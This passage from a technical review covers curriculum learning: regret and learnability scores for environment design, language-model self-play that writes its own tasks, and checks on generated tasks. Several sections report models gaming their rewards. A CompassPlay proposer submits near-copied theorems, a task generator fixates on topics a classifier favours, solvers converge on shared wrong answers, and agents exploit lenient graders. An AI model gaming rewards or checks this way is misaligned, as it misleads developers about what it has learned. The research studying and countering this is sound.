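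PAIRED can also get stuck on easy levels. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained PAIRED on a car-racing game in which the teacher draws the track. The teacher found simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not, and kept making them. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive a simple round track. The regret estimate was correct, since the protagonist was doing much worse than it could have, but a large regret doesn't ensure that a student will learn from the level.

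Mediratta and colleagues tried two changes to PAIRED. They rewarded the teacher and students for keeping their choices varied, since the teacher tended to settle on a narrow set of designs, and they trained the protagonist to copy the antagonist. In sparse mazes with at most 25 walls, the original PAIRED solved 24% of test attempts. Copying alone gave 18%, variety alone 45%, and the two together 59%. Another method, which selects from random levels, solved 64%. In the racing game, the best combination had each student copy the other, and it outperformed the method that selects from random levels.

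### Cheaper estimates

That rival was a version of Prioritised Level Replay. A program draws random levels, scores each one from the student's attempts, stores the highest-scoring levels, and trains the student on them. This method needs neither a second student nor a trained teacher. A variant, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels. Both usually score levels with one of two estimates of regret.

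Both estimates use the student's value function V, a network that predicts the return from the current observation. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, replaces the best possible return with the highest return that the student has ever got on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ (R_max − V(o_t))

Here T is the length of the attempt, o_t is the observation at step t, R_max is the highest return so far, and the sum runs over all steps. Positive value loss, or PVL, averages the amounts by which events turned out better than the student predicted:

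PVL = (1/T) Σ max(A_t, 0), with A_t = Σ (γλ)^(k−t) δ_k

The inner sum runs over steps k from t to the end. The prediction error δ_k is r_k + γV(o_{k+1}) − V(o_k), the reward plus the discounted new prediction minus the old prediction. γ is the discount factor, and λ sets how much weight later errors get.

Applying these formulas to the four levels shows why they may mislead. Suppose the student has mastered a level but its value function predicts only 0.8 throughout. The highest return is 1, so MaxMC is 0.2. On a solvable level that the student has never solved, the highest return is 0, so if the value function predicts 0.1, MaxMC is −0.1, and the mastered level scores higher. PVL has a similar bias, because a student that always fails rarely does better than its value function predicts.

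Rutherford and colleagues tested the estimates in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates by laser range readings. They took an agent trained with MaxMC and collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that mastered levels often scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the estimates fail because the robot sees little of its surroundings, so the value function predicts its return badly.

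The correlations are modest. The methods were designed to find levels that the student could not solve, but students already solved the levels stored for training 84% to 97% of the time on average. The mean learnability of these levels was only 0.01 or 0.02, out of a possible 0.25.

### Sampling by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the estimates with a direct measurement. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, draws several thousand random levels (5,000 in JaxNav), runs the current student on all of them without training it, and calculates the learnability of each as p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. It then trains the student on the highest-scoring levels, in some settings mixed with random ones, and draws a new batch after about 50 updates. The selected levels had a mean learnability of 0.22 and a mean success rate of 59%.

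To compare the methods, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each trained agent ten times on each. They picked the levels where that agent had done worst and ran it on them again, so that bad luck in the first runs would not count against it. On these worst levels, sampling by learnability beat random sampling and the regret-based methods in both single-robot JaxNav and standard mazes. Average performance over all 10,000 levels hardly differed between methods, because every agent solved most of them. In a version of JaxNav with four robots, the older regret-based methods had not beaten random sampling.

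The researchers also tested a teacher that scored levels by 1 − p but could draw only solvable ones, which makes the score very close to true regret. It did as well as learnability. When it could draw any level, it did badly because it favored unsolvable ones. Regret was therefore a good objective in this test, but the unrestricted teacher lacked information about which levels were solvable.

Part of the gain comes from leaving out levels that the student always or never solves. A teacher that gave all other levels the same score still beat the regret-based methods, though by less. The exact success rate at which the score peaked mattered little in JaxNav. A peak at 0.6 did slightly better than the usual 0.5, but a peak at 0.99 did poorly.

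The method works only for deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, and it needs many extra attempts. These attempts took little time in simulators that can run thousands of levels at once on a graphics processor, about 2 seconds of each 38-second round in the standard mazes. They would take much longer if each attempt required an hour of work by a language model.

Later researchers have also used learnability as a score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose levels because of the weaknesses that Rutherford and colleagues found. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates research tasks in machine learning, and one of them is to design a teacher that chooses levels, starting from the code for Sampling for Learnability. It still lists regret and positive value loss among the objectives that a teacher can use, so learnability has not replaced them.

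### Why learning can stall with true regret

Even a teacher that knew the true regret of every level could choose badly. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample with two kinds of maze in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. One is a T-shaped corridor with the goal at the end of the left or right arm, but the student cannot see which. It gets 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. The other is an ordinary maze, where reaching the goal earns at most 0.9 and failing earns 0.

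The student can only guess in the T-mazes, so its best average return is 0. The best policy for each individual T-maze goes straight to the goal and gets 1, so the student's regret is 1.0, and training cannot reduce it. Its regret on an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, even if it has learned nothing about mazes. A teacher that maximises regret will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right. The guarantee holds, because the student has reached the lowest possible worst-case regret, but the student may still be unable to solve an ordinary maze.

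Learnability has the same problem. A student that guesses in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, which gives the mazes the highest possible learnability score, 0.25. A generated task can have this fault too if its instruction omits something the grader requires, such as the name of the output file. The student can only guess, and its mixed results make the task look useful for training.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains the student in stages, starting with ordinary regret-based training. The program then fixes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels chosen so far, and removes those levels from the teacher's choices. In the next stage, the teacher maximises regret over the remaining levels, and the student can change its behaviour only in situations that cannot arise on the earlier levels. In the example, the student first learns to guess in T-mazes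 and then moves on to ordinary mazes. If each stage reaches equilibrium, the student keeps its original guarantee, and its worst regret on the remaining levels cannot rise.

In practice, Beukman and colleagues ran each stage for a fixed time and used only a few stages. They compared ReMiDi with level replay, and gave both methods the true regret so that errors in estimating it could not explain the difference in results. In one test, the student had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The correct lever earned 1 and a wrong one −1, but the rewards were ten times as large on hidden levels, where the student could not see which lever was correct. A student that guesses on hidden levels has a regret of about 19.7, while regret on visible levels cannot exceed 2. Level replay trained its student almost entirely on hidden levels. That student did no better than chance on them, as expected, but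 it also failed on visible levels. ReMiDi's student also performed at chance on hidden levels, but always pulled the correct lever on visible ones. In a walking task for simulated robots, the ant-shaped robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with level replay.

These environments show that the problem can occur, but not that it is common, because the researchers built them to contain regret that no student could remove. They acknowledge that the problem had not been major in many earlier benchmarks. In some of those, one policy could do well on every level, and the usual estimates of regret were too inaccurate to make the teacher keep choosing levels with irremovable regret. They expect the problem to matter more as the estimates improve and environments become more complex. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a situation could have arisen on an earlier level. The program could do this exactly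 in the experiments, but that may be impractical elsewhere.

### Giving never-solved levels a score of zero

Mead and colleagues returned to the problem of estimating regret, and argued that the existing estimates look for the wrong sign. On a hard level, a student will more often do worse than it expected than better. Their estimate, maximised negative advantage, compares the most promising point in an attempt with what followed. For a stretch of n steps starting at step t,

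G_t = V_max − (rewards over the n steps + γⁿ V(s_{t+n}))

where s_{t+n} is the state at the end of the stretch. V_max is the highest total that the student could count on at any point in the stretch, adding the rewards so far to the predicted return from there. The full score averages G_t over stretches of different lengths and over all the steps of the attempt. Suppose a student predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze, gets close to the goal and predicts 0.8, and then takes a wrong turn and fails. Ignoring discounting, G_t for the whole attempt is 0.8. The student had come within reach of a good result and lost it, so there is probably something to learn.

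V_max is only a prediction, so a value function that is too optimistic could give a high score to an impossible level. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero if the student has never solved the level.

They tested the estimate with level replay, ACCEL, and a new teacher called DEGen. DEGen fills in the level as the student explores it, so it can be rewarded for individual decisions as well as for the completed level. The table gives average success rates on hand-designed test levels. In Sokoban, the agent must push every box to a storage place.

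| Method and score | Standard mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| Sampling for Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| Level replay, PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| Level replay, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| Level replay, new estimate | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, new estimate | 91% | 90% | 21% |
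| DEGen, new estimate | 96% | 93% | 49% |

In the mazes with a key, level replay with either of the older estimates did worse than random sampling, so using a bad estimate of regret can be worse than using none. The new estimate worked much better in these mazes. DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the training levels. On 21 × 21 grids, it reached 80%, compared with 43% for level replay and 31% for ACCEL, all with the new estimate. However, DEGen took about four times as long to train as either of them.

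Some of the results were reversed in Sokoban, where MaxMC did far better than the new estimate with ACCEL and equally well with level replay. Mead and colleagues point out that most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since one unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, and that many of the others are hard. They suggest that MaxMC may work better when hard levels make up a large share of those with a score above zero. The many impossible levels probably also explain why learnability did poorly, because a beginner that solves almost nothing gives almost every level a score of zero. Four of the 20 test levels were not solved by any method.

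The zero rule discards the level with the highest true regret in the four-level table, the solvable one that the student has never solved. It can also discard levels that the student is just beginning to solve. A student with a 5% success rate has a 44% chance of failing 16 attempts in a row, and Gandhi and colleagues discarded a command-line task if o3 failed all 16 of its attempts.

Such a level may be lost only temporarily, because a student may learn enough from easier levels to solve it by chance, after which the level can get a high score. The results for the mazes with a key suggest that this often happens, since the rule did not prevent students from learning to use keys. But it requires levels of intermediate difficulty. Mead and colleagues also compared only the complete estimate with the older ones, so their experiments don't show how many useful levels the rule itself excluded.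 A teacher needs evidence beyond the student's own attempts, such as a solution found by another program, to tell unsolved but solvable levels from impossible ones.

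## Language models that write their own training tasks

When a task is a small program, a computer can run it to find the right answer, even if the agent being trained can't work it out. Researchers use this in self-play, where a language model acts as both a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them. Reinforcement learning updates both roles, and the improved model starts the next round. People don't have to write the tasks, and the tasks can get harder as the solver improves. But researchers now have to specify two rewards and could get either one wrong, and each role's mistakes become training data for the other.

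### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that much of the later research builds on. A single model both proposes tasks and solves them. As proposer, it writes a Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it is given one of three types of task: predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program from a short description and examples of inputs and outputs. In the third type, the program must also work on examples the solver has not seen. Training began with one trivial program, which returned its input.

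A program must pass three checks before its task enters the training pool. It must run without an error and return something, avoid certain packages that could damage the system, and give the same output when run twice. Zhao and colleagues chose two runs to save computation, but a program that prints the result of a coin toss would pass that last check half the time.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To set the proposer's reward, the solver attempts the task several times. If p is its success rate,

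proposer reward = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

When the solver makes eight attempts at each task, a task solved once gets a reward of 0.875, the highest possible, and a task never solved gets zero. A faulty task that the solver passes once by luck also gets 0.875, so the checks have to exclude such tasks.

The method worked well on problems that the proposer had not written. A 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 50.4%, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. The proposer's reward contributed little to this gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role in another 7-billion-parameter model, the final average fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. It fell further, to 43.8%, when they stopped showing the proposer examples of earlier tasks.

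Self-play may mostly make a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, rather than give it new abilities. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, gave models trained this way many attempts at each benchmark problem. The trained models did better than the originals when only a few attempts counted. With many attempts, the originals did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

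### Majority votes instead of answers

A mathematics problem in words has no program that can be run to check the answer. The proposer could supply its own solution, but Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, point out that the proposer and solver start from the same model and are equally likely to be wrong. Instead, they have the solver answer each question several times, and they reward the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A control that rewarded only the format of the answer reached 83% and 55%, so better formatting could account for 11 of the 16 points gained on equations.

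*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also uses majority votes, with separate copies of a model as proposer and solver. The solver answers each question ten times, and p is the share of answers that match the most common one. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The solver then trains on questions where three to seven answers match the most common one. The proposer's reward favors questions on which only half the answers agree, and a majority vote is less reliable on these than on questions where nearly all the answers agree.

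The votes did become less reliable. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each of three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that standard, the majority answer was right 79% of the time after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. Over these rounds, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6% to 49.9%. In a comparison that ran for a fourth round, the score fell from 49.1% to 46.5%.

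Wrong majority answers are probably not the only reason for the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse when Gemini judged 71% of its majority answers to be right, while the larger model kept improving until that share had fallen to 49%. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model on its own output also makes the output less varied and exaggerates the model's biases. The comparison of the two models doesn't rule out wrong answers as the cause, since a smaller model may tolerate fewer of them.

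### Self-play without the checks

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the checks and the rewards separately. Their filter on proposed tasks, which they call a gate, admits a task to the pool only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any response in a readable format enters.

They trained one 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs, and repeated the experiment in a small language made for the purpose. The language has two integer variables and 15 operators, such as addition and "greater than". Every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. The model had never seen the language, so behavior learned in earlier training could not explain the results.

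The solver's reward depended on either the true output or agreement among the solver's 16 answers to a task. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's pass rate. The program measured that rate against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. The table shows accuracy after training in each of the seven configurations.

| Solver's reward | Proposer's reward | Gate | Python | Small language |
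|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | True output | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | Own claim | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| True output | Own claim | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Agreement | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Agreement | Own claim | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

On Python, every run that used the gate learned, while every run without it ended near zero. The ungated models also became worse at finding inputs and writing code. With the gate on, a solver that never received a true answer performed almost as well as one that received true answers.

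Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more for stability than the reward does. The Python results support this, but in the small language, a solver rewarded for the true output stayed near its starting accuracy even without a gate. They explain that the language makes ambiguous outputs impossible, so it already serves the gate's purpose. The improvements with the gate on are uncertain in the small language, because the test had only 150 problems and each score has a standard error of about 0.04, but the fall to 0.18 is much too large to be chance.

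### Two routes to collapse

The ungated solvers rewarded for agreement learned to agree on wrong answers. Each answer's reward is the share of the 16 answers that match it, including itself. If twelve answers are right and the other four are all different, each right answer gets 0.75, whereas sixteen identical wrong answers get 1 each. Once all the answers match, their scores are equal, so they have no effect on training and cannot correct the error. Within about 200 steps, the gap between the reward and the true accuracy was close to its maximum of 1, meaning that the solvers got almost full reward for answers that were nearly all wrong.

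Solvers rewarded for the true output failed differently. Without the gate, the pool filled with programs that had more than one possible output, such as a program that prints the members of a set in an order that changes between runs. The grader accepts only the recorded output, so it rejects a solver that gives another possible one. These false failures give the solver little to learn from, and they raise the proposer's reward, which is higher when the solver fails.

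The claim that no reward can replace the gate may be too broad. Pu and colleagues give the proposer the highest reward for a task that the solver never solves, whereas Absolute Zero gives no reward for such a task. They did not test whether giving no reward for unsolved tasks would have slowed the collapse.

Two of the ungated Python runs rewarded the solver for agreement and differed only in the proposer's reward. To the surprise of Pu and colleagues, the run whose proposer was measured against the true output collapsed sooner. They think this proposer wrote cleaner, more clearly structured programs, on which the solver's answers came to agree more easily. Measuring the proposer against the true output did not help the solver, which still received full reward for agreeing on a wrong answer. With the gate on, the same two rewards gave an accuracy of 0.67.

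The evidence for this explanation is weak. Pu and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, so the cleaner programs would slow the collapse. The comparison also rests on two runs, and in the small language the proposer with access to the truth ended with the better solver, at 0.38 against 0.18. The runs do show that giving the proposer the truth does not protect a solver that is rewarded for something other than the truth.

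### Small leaks in the gate

A real filter will let some bad tasks through, so Pu and colleagues also tested gates that admitted a program that failed the check with probability ε, the leak rate. The solver's reward depended on agreement, and the proposer's reward depended on its own claims. The researchers measured accuracy on predicting Python outputs, which was the skill being trained, and on a mixed set that included easier and less closely related problems.

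| Leak rate | Output prediction | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 | 0.619 |
| 5% | 0.668 | |
| 20% | 0.651 | |
| 40% | 0.004 | 0.329 |
| 70% | | 0.305 |

The first sign of trouble was in the training data. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the output test hardly changed. At 40%, the model could no longer predict outputs, but its mixed score was still slightly above its starting value of 0.313. A developer who looked only at the mixed score might conclude that training had helped little, and miss that the model had lost the skill it was meant to learn. Comparing the score with that of the strictly gated run, which was almost twice as high, would have revealed the problem.

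Pu and colleagues tested whether a small leak might help later in training by admitting more varied tasks. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs were entering the pool, mostly because their difficulty no longer suited the solver. They trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then switched to a 5% leak. The run kept pace with the strictly gated one until step 400, but by step 500 it had fallen to 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strictly gated run. Yet the run that leaked 5% from the start lost almost nothing, so either the damage depends on when the leak begins or runs vary more than the table suggests.

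A developer cannot apply these rates to another system as error rates. A 5% leak means that 5% of the programs that should be rejected enter the pool, and their share of the pool depends on how many bad programs the proposer writes. A bad task also changes the proposer that writes later tasks, which does not happen when the tasks are fixed.

### Changing the proposer's reward

Other researchers have concentrated on what the proposer earns. The table shows four rewards for a valid task that the solver attempts eight times.

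| Proposer's reward | Never solved | Solved once | Solved 4 times | Solved 7 times | Always solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Pu and colleagues | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Chae and colleagues | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Learnability, p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 |

Chae and colleagues replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one that peaks at a success rate of 50%, where learnability also peaks, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They infer that R-Zero's gains come from other parts of its design, since it uses a reward of the same shape. The result is evidence against a general rule that tasks should have a 50% success rate, but it comes from one framework and small models, and the 2% drop could partly be chance.

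*CompassPlay* (2026) starts from the observation that two equally difficult tasks may teach different things. Its reward compares gradients, which give the direction in which each of the model's parameters would have to change to reduce an error. One gradient comes from a correct solution to the proposed task, and the other from correct solutions to 32 human-written mathematics problems that the proposer never sees. If g is the first gradient and h the second, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

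reward = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The reward is 1 if both point the same way, and 0 if training on the task would have no immediate effect on the mathematics problems. As in Absolute Zero, tasks that the solver always or never solves do not receive this reward.

Over three runs of each method, the new reward averaged 58.4% accuracy on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% for Absolute Zero. Part of the advantage came from extra computation. When both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, the new reward led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. The new reward also used information from the 32 problems, which Absolute Zero did not have. A single run that trained only the solver reached 48.0% on mathematics, about the same as Absolute Zero, which again suggests that the usual proposer reward adds little.

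The experiment showed that a better reward can make valid tasks more useful. It kept Absolute Zero's checks, so it does not contradict Pu and colleagues, and it did not test whether such a reward could keep training stable without those checks.

A second experiment in *CompassPlay* shows the proposer gaming its reward. The tasks were theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The proposer was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, and received a higher reward if its new theorem had a similar gradient. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible new theorems were near-copies of the theorems the proposer was given, many with only the names changed. The copies were valid and provable, so the proof checker did not reject them.

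Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying rate to below 0.5%. The method then needed 40% fewer GPU-hours than one with a difficulty-based reward to prove the same number of theorems. After 150 iterations, however, the two methods had proved almost the same number (2,031 and 2,010 out of 3,323), and each was run only once.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* replaces the solver's attempts with a prediction. A small classifier uses a fixed language model's internal activity on a task to estimate whether the task is useful, meaning that the solver would succeed in one to three of eight attempts. On a set of code puzzles of which half were useful, the classifier was right about 65% of the time. Training on these predictions raised the share of useful tasks from 10.1% to 20.0%. Training on the solver's real results reached only 14.0% and used more than twice as many attempts.

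But the generator also learned what kind of puzzle the classifier scored highly. About 74% of its puzzles were now about sorting or order, compared with 32% for the most common topic before training. Using the lower of two classifiers' scores reduced this only to 69%. Training a second classifier on tasks that the first had wrongly rated as useful, and again using the lower score, worked better. The most common topic's share fell to 32%, and 15.3% of tasks were useful, though this was a single run. When the second classifier alone supplied the reward, the generator switched to text puzzles so easy that the solver got 89% of them right in all eight attempts.

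The same approach produced many software bugs that were too hard for the solver. In the repositories used for training, the share of bugs in the intended difficulty range rose from 22% to 27%, but the share that the solver never fixed rose from 17% to 55%. The solver did not change, so these figures measure how hard the bugs were, not how much a solver would learn from them.

### Tasks that the proposer has completed

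Running a program twice can't check tasks such as using an application or moving objects around a simulated house. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer explores the environment, chooses a goal and carries it out before writing the final instruction. A program saves the state the proposer reached, and the solver passes if it ends in a matching state. The proposer can also save intermediate states, so a solver that fails can still get partial credit.

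The proposer's reward peaks at 50%, like the one that lowered accuracy for Chae and colleagues, and adds bonuses for intermediate goals and for using different types of action. A proposer could collect the goal bonus by declaring the same goal repeatedly, so the program ignores duplicate goals and excludes tasks that contain them from the solver's training. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated applications, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.7% of tasks, compared with 62.7% after training on human-written tasks.

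The saved state proves that someone can reach the goal, but not that the instruction describes it. Liu and colleagues check that every application and object named in the instruction appeared in the proposer's attempt. An instruction could pass this check and still omit a detail, such as which of two drawers to use, so a solver that chose the wrong drawer would fail.

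## Checking that a generated task can be solved

Few generators carry out a task before writing it down, so developers need other evidence that it can be done. They can run the task, test it with a reference solution, search for a route to the goal, let a capable agent or a person try it, or compare the instruction with the reference solution. These checks are listed roughly from least to most effort, and the later ones find faults that the earlier ones miss.

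### From running the task to reading it

Running the code shows whether it crashes. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran each part of Agent World Model's 1,000 environments and sent any error message back to the language model that had written it, for up to five rounds. Between 87% and 88% of the databases, sample records and programs worked at the first attempt. Two other language models then inspected 100 of the finished environments, and one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Many of these bugs affected only unusual inputs, which a quick run would not have tried.

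The next check is whether the reference solution passes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection prepared tasks for training its model Beam. For command-line tasks, a script containing the reference solution had to pass all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to fail all five. Repetition exposes tasks whose result varies between runs, as the two-run check in self-play was meant to do. If the reference solution passes half the time, it has a 3% chance of passing all five runs. If it passes 90% of the time, the chance is 59%, so the check often misses milder unreliability.

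A passing script doesn't prove that an agent could do the task. For example, a script that simply writes the right answer to a file will pass even if the data needed to work out the answer are missing. Reflection therefore also had agents attempt the tasks from start to finish.

Comparing the instruction with everything else in the task takes judgement. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must audit a service and write a secure replacement for part of it. The folder that should hold the service's code is empty, and the grader needs a reference program that the environment never creates. In another example from the paper, the grader rejects a server setting copied exactly from the instruction.

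For its software tasks, Reflection had a language model judge whether a solver could work out every tested requirement from the visible material. The model did not see the reference solution, because knowing the answer can make a vague instruction look clear. It judged each criterion three times, and a single negative verdict removed the task. Another agent looked for ambiguity by writing a different solution that followed the instruction and running it to see whether the grader rejected it.

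### Defects in 500 generated websites

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* gives the most detailed count of such faults. The researchers had language models write 500 websites for shopping, social media, banking, education, healthcare and government, with 6,842 tasks in all. They sorted the faults into four types.

| Type of defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Structural | The link to the checkout page leads nowhere |
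| Semantic | A price field contains "TBD" |
| Consistency | A product costs $49 in the list and $59 on its own page |
| Feasibility | The "Add to cart" button does not respond |

The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, 4.9 of which blocked a task. To test whether a task could be solved, a program tried every available action from the starting state, then every action from each new state, and so on. It stopped when it met the task's completion rule or reached a step limit. It found a way to complete 48.6% of the tasks.

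One of the failed tasks was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. Each page of the site looked plausible by itself, but the mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its product page. There was no working route to the cart, and the "Add to cart" button changed the display without adding anything to the cart's record. The completion rule required an order with the status "placed", but no button on the site could set that status.

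Semantic and structural defects were the most common, but feasibility defects were the most likely to block a task. This is partly because the researchers attributed a blocked task to a feasibility defect whenever several types were involved. A second experiment avoided this problem by putting particular defects back into repaired sites and training an agent on each version. Feasibility defects, such as missing submit buttons and inaccessible forms, reduced the agent's success most. Structural defects that cut off necessary pages were also very harmful, while many semantic defects made little difference.

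The number of defects is therefore a poor guide to how many tasks work. Wang and colleagues compared Agent World Model's environments with those of another generator, EnvScaler. In one of the two models' inspections, EnvScaler had fewer bugs per environment (1.82 against 4.13), but bugs blocked more of its tasks (57.1% against 14.0%).

### Repairing the websites

The repair process in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* is a loop:

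1. Simple programs check the links, pages and database fields, and four language-model checkers each look for one type of defect.
2. When a checker reports a defect, another checker examines what it might affect. A broken link, for example, leads to a new check of whether the tasks are feasible.
3. The system accepts reports with high confidence or high severity. It gives priority to defects that are severe, affect many pages and tasks, or underlie other defects, and lowers the priority of expensive repairs.
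4. It repairs the defect with the highest priority, then checks the affected tasks and the neighbouring pages again.
5. The loop is meant to end when no serious defect remains and every task has a route to its goal.

Three rounds of repair reduced the average number of defects from 12.4 to 4.2 and raised the share of feasible tasks to 90.7%. By the end of the full process, which took about 18 minutes per site, the average was 3.3 defects and 94.8% of tasks were feasible. The simple programs alone took half a minute but raised the feasible share only to 53.2%. People who tried the tasks succeeded on 36.9% of them before any repair, 27.2% after the simple repairs, and 91.4% after the full process, so partial repair can evidently make a site worse to use.

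Because the search for routes also guided the repairs, the 94.8% might overstate the method's success. The researchers wrote a second search program with a different search order, and it found routes for 92.9% of a sample of 720 tasks. They also replayed 240 tasks by hand and completed 91.7% of them. They were checking their own work, but the similar results make it unlikely that the improvement comes only from a lenient search.

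A repair can also make a task unsolvable. The system resolved the conflict over the mouse's price by copying the database's price, $24.99, to every page. If the database had listed $34.99, the same repair would have made the site consistent but left no mouse under $30 to buy. Only checking the task again after the repair would have caught this.

Repair also improved training. The researchers trained a small agent on the generated sites and tested it on three outside benchmarks without further training. The last column adds a reward for partial progress, so comparing the first two columns shows the effect of the repairs more clearly.

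| Benchmark | Raw sites | Repaired sites | Repaired sites, partial-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (180 tasks) | 12.4% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| WebShop | 29.6% | 37.2% | 43.8% |
| MiniWoB++ | 38.9% | 48.5% | 55.4% |

Repair clearly improves results on WebShop and MiniWoB++, whose sites resemble the generated ones more closely than WebArena's do. On WebArena, the gain of 2.3 points is within the margin of error. On generated sites kept out of training, an agent trained with the full method succeeded 58.7% of the time. Leaving out only the feasibility checker reduced this to 38.5%.

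### What other pipelines discarded

Other developers mostly discard faulty tasks instead of repairing them. Yao and colleagues started with 14,399 command-line environments from a public collection called TMax. GPT-5.4 read each instruction, grader and container definition without running anything, and judged 35.8% of the environments free of faults. The most common fault was a grader that accepts work even when the task hasn't been done. GPT-5.4 then attempted each remaining task twice, and the researchers dropped those it failed both times. About 3,500 environments were left, so the second step must have removed roughly 1,600, almost a third of those judged free of faults.

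Even 35.8% is probably too high. Claude Opus 4.8 rejudged 120 of the environments without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. It agreed on 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had called faulty, but on only 6 of the 15 that GPT-5.4 had called clean. Fifteen is a small sample, but a verdict of faulty seems much more dependable than a verdict of clean. Two strong models can disagree about which tasks are correct, so Li and colleagues' description of correctness checking as well established is true only of the methods.

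Across models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning on the reduced collection produced an average gain 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another than training on the full TMax collection. The filter also removed very hard tasks and tasks with weak graders, so these results don't show that removing impossible tasks caused the improvement.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, generated tasks in which an agent trains a model on a small dataset and earns rewards for passing a series of score thresholds. They began with 1,200 tasks. For 1,119 of these, a language model wrote a working program to produce the data within five attempts, and 1,106 also got a working evaluator. The largest loss came at the last step, which left 912. If a higher score is better, that step required

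s₁ > s₂ > … > s_k and s₁ > s_random

where s₁ is the hardest threshold, s_k the easiest, and s_random the score of a file of random predictions. The thresholds are the measured scores of baseline methods that should range from simple to sophisticated.

This comparison takes almost no computation, yet it removed 194 tasks that had run without an error. But only the hardest threshold has to beat random predictions, so an agent could still pass an easier one by guessing. The rule may also discard sound tasks, because the datasets have only 50 to 200 examples, few enough that a better method can score below a worse one by chance.

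Reflection reduced several million tasks, some bought or public and some generated, to nearly one million. During training, it also removed any task that an agent gamed in a new way, so the pool shrank with each round of experiments. This rule is sensible for training, but the remaining tasks are those whose loopholes the agent had not found or the monitors had missed. A low rate of gaming on such a pool would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves on new tasks.

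Zhou and colleagues kept 76% of their tasks and Yao and colleagues kept about 24%, but these figures cannot be used to rank the generators because the two groups looked for different faults and wanted different levels of difficulty.

### Impossible or merely hard

A task that no agent has solved may be impossible, or it may just be too hard for the agents that tried it. Reflection discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed in all of a fixed number of attempts, but acknowledged that repeated failure doesn't prove a task impossible.

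If an agent solves a task with probability p, it fails n independent attempts with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

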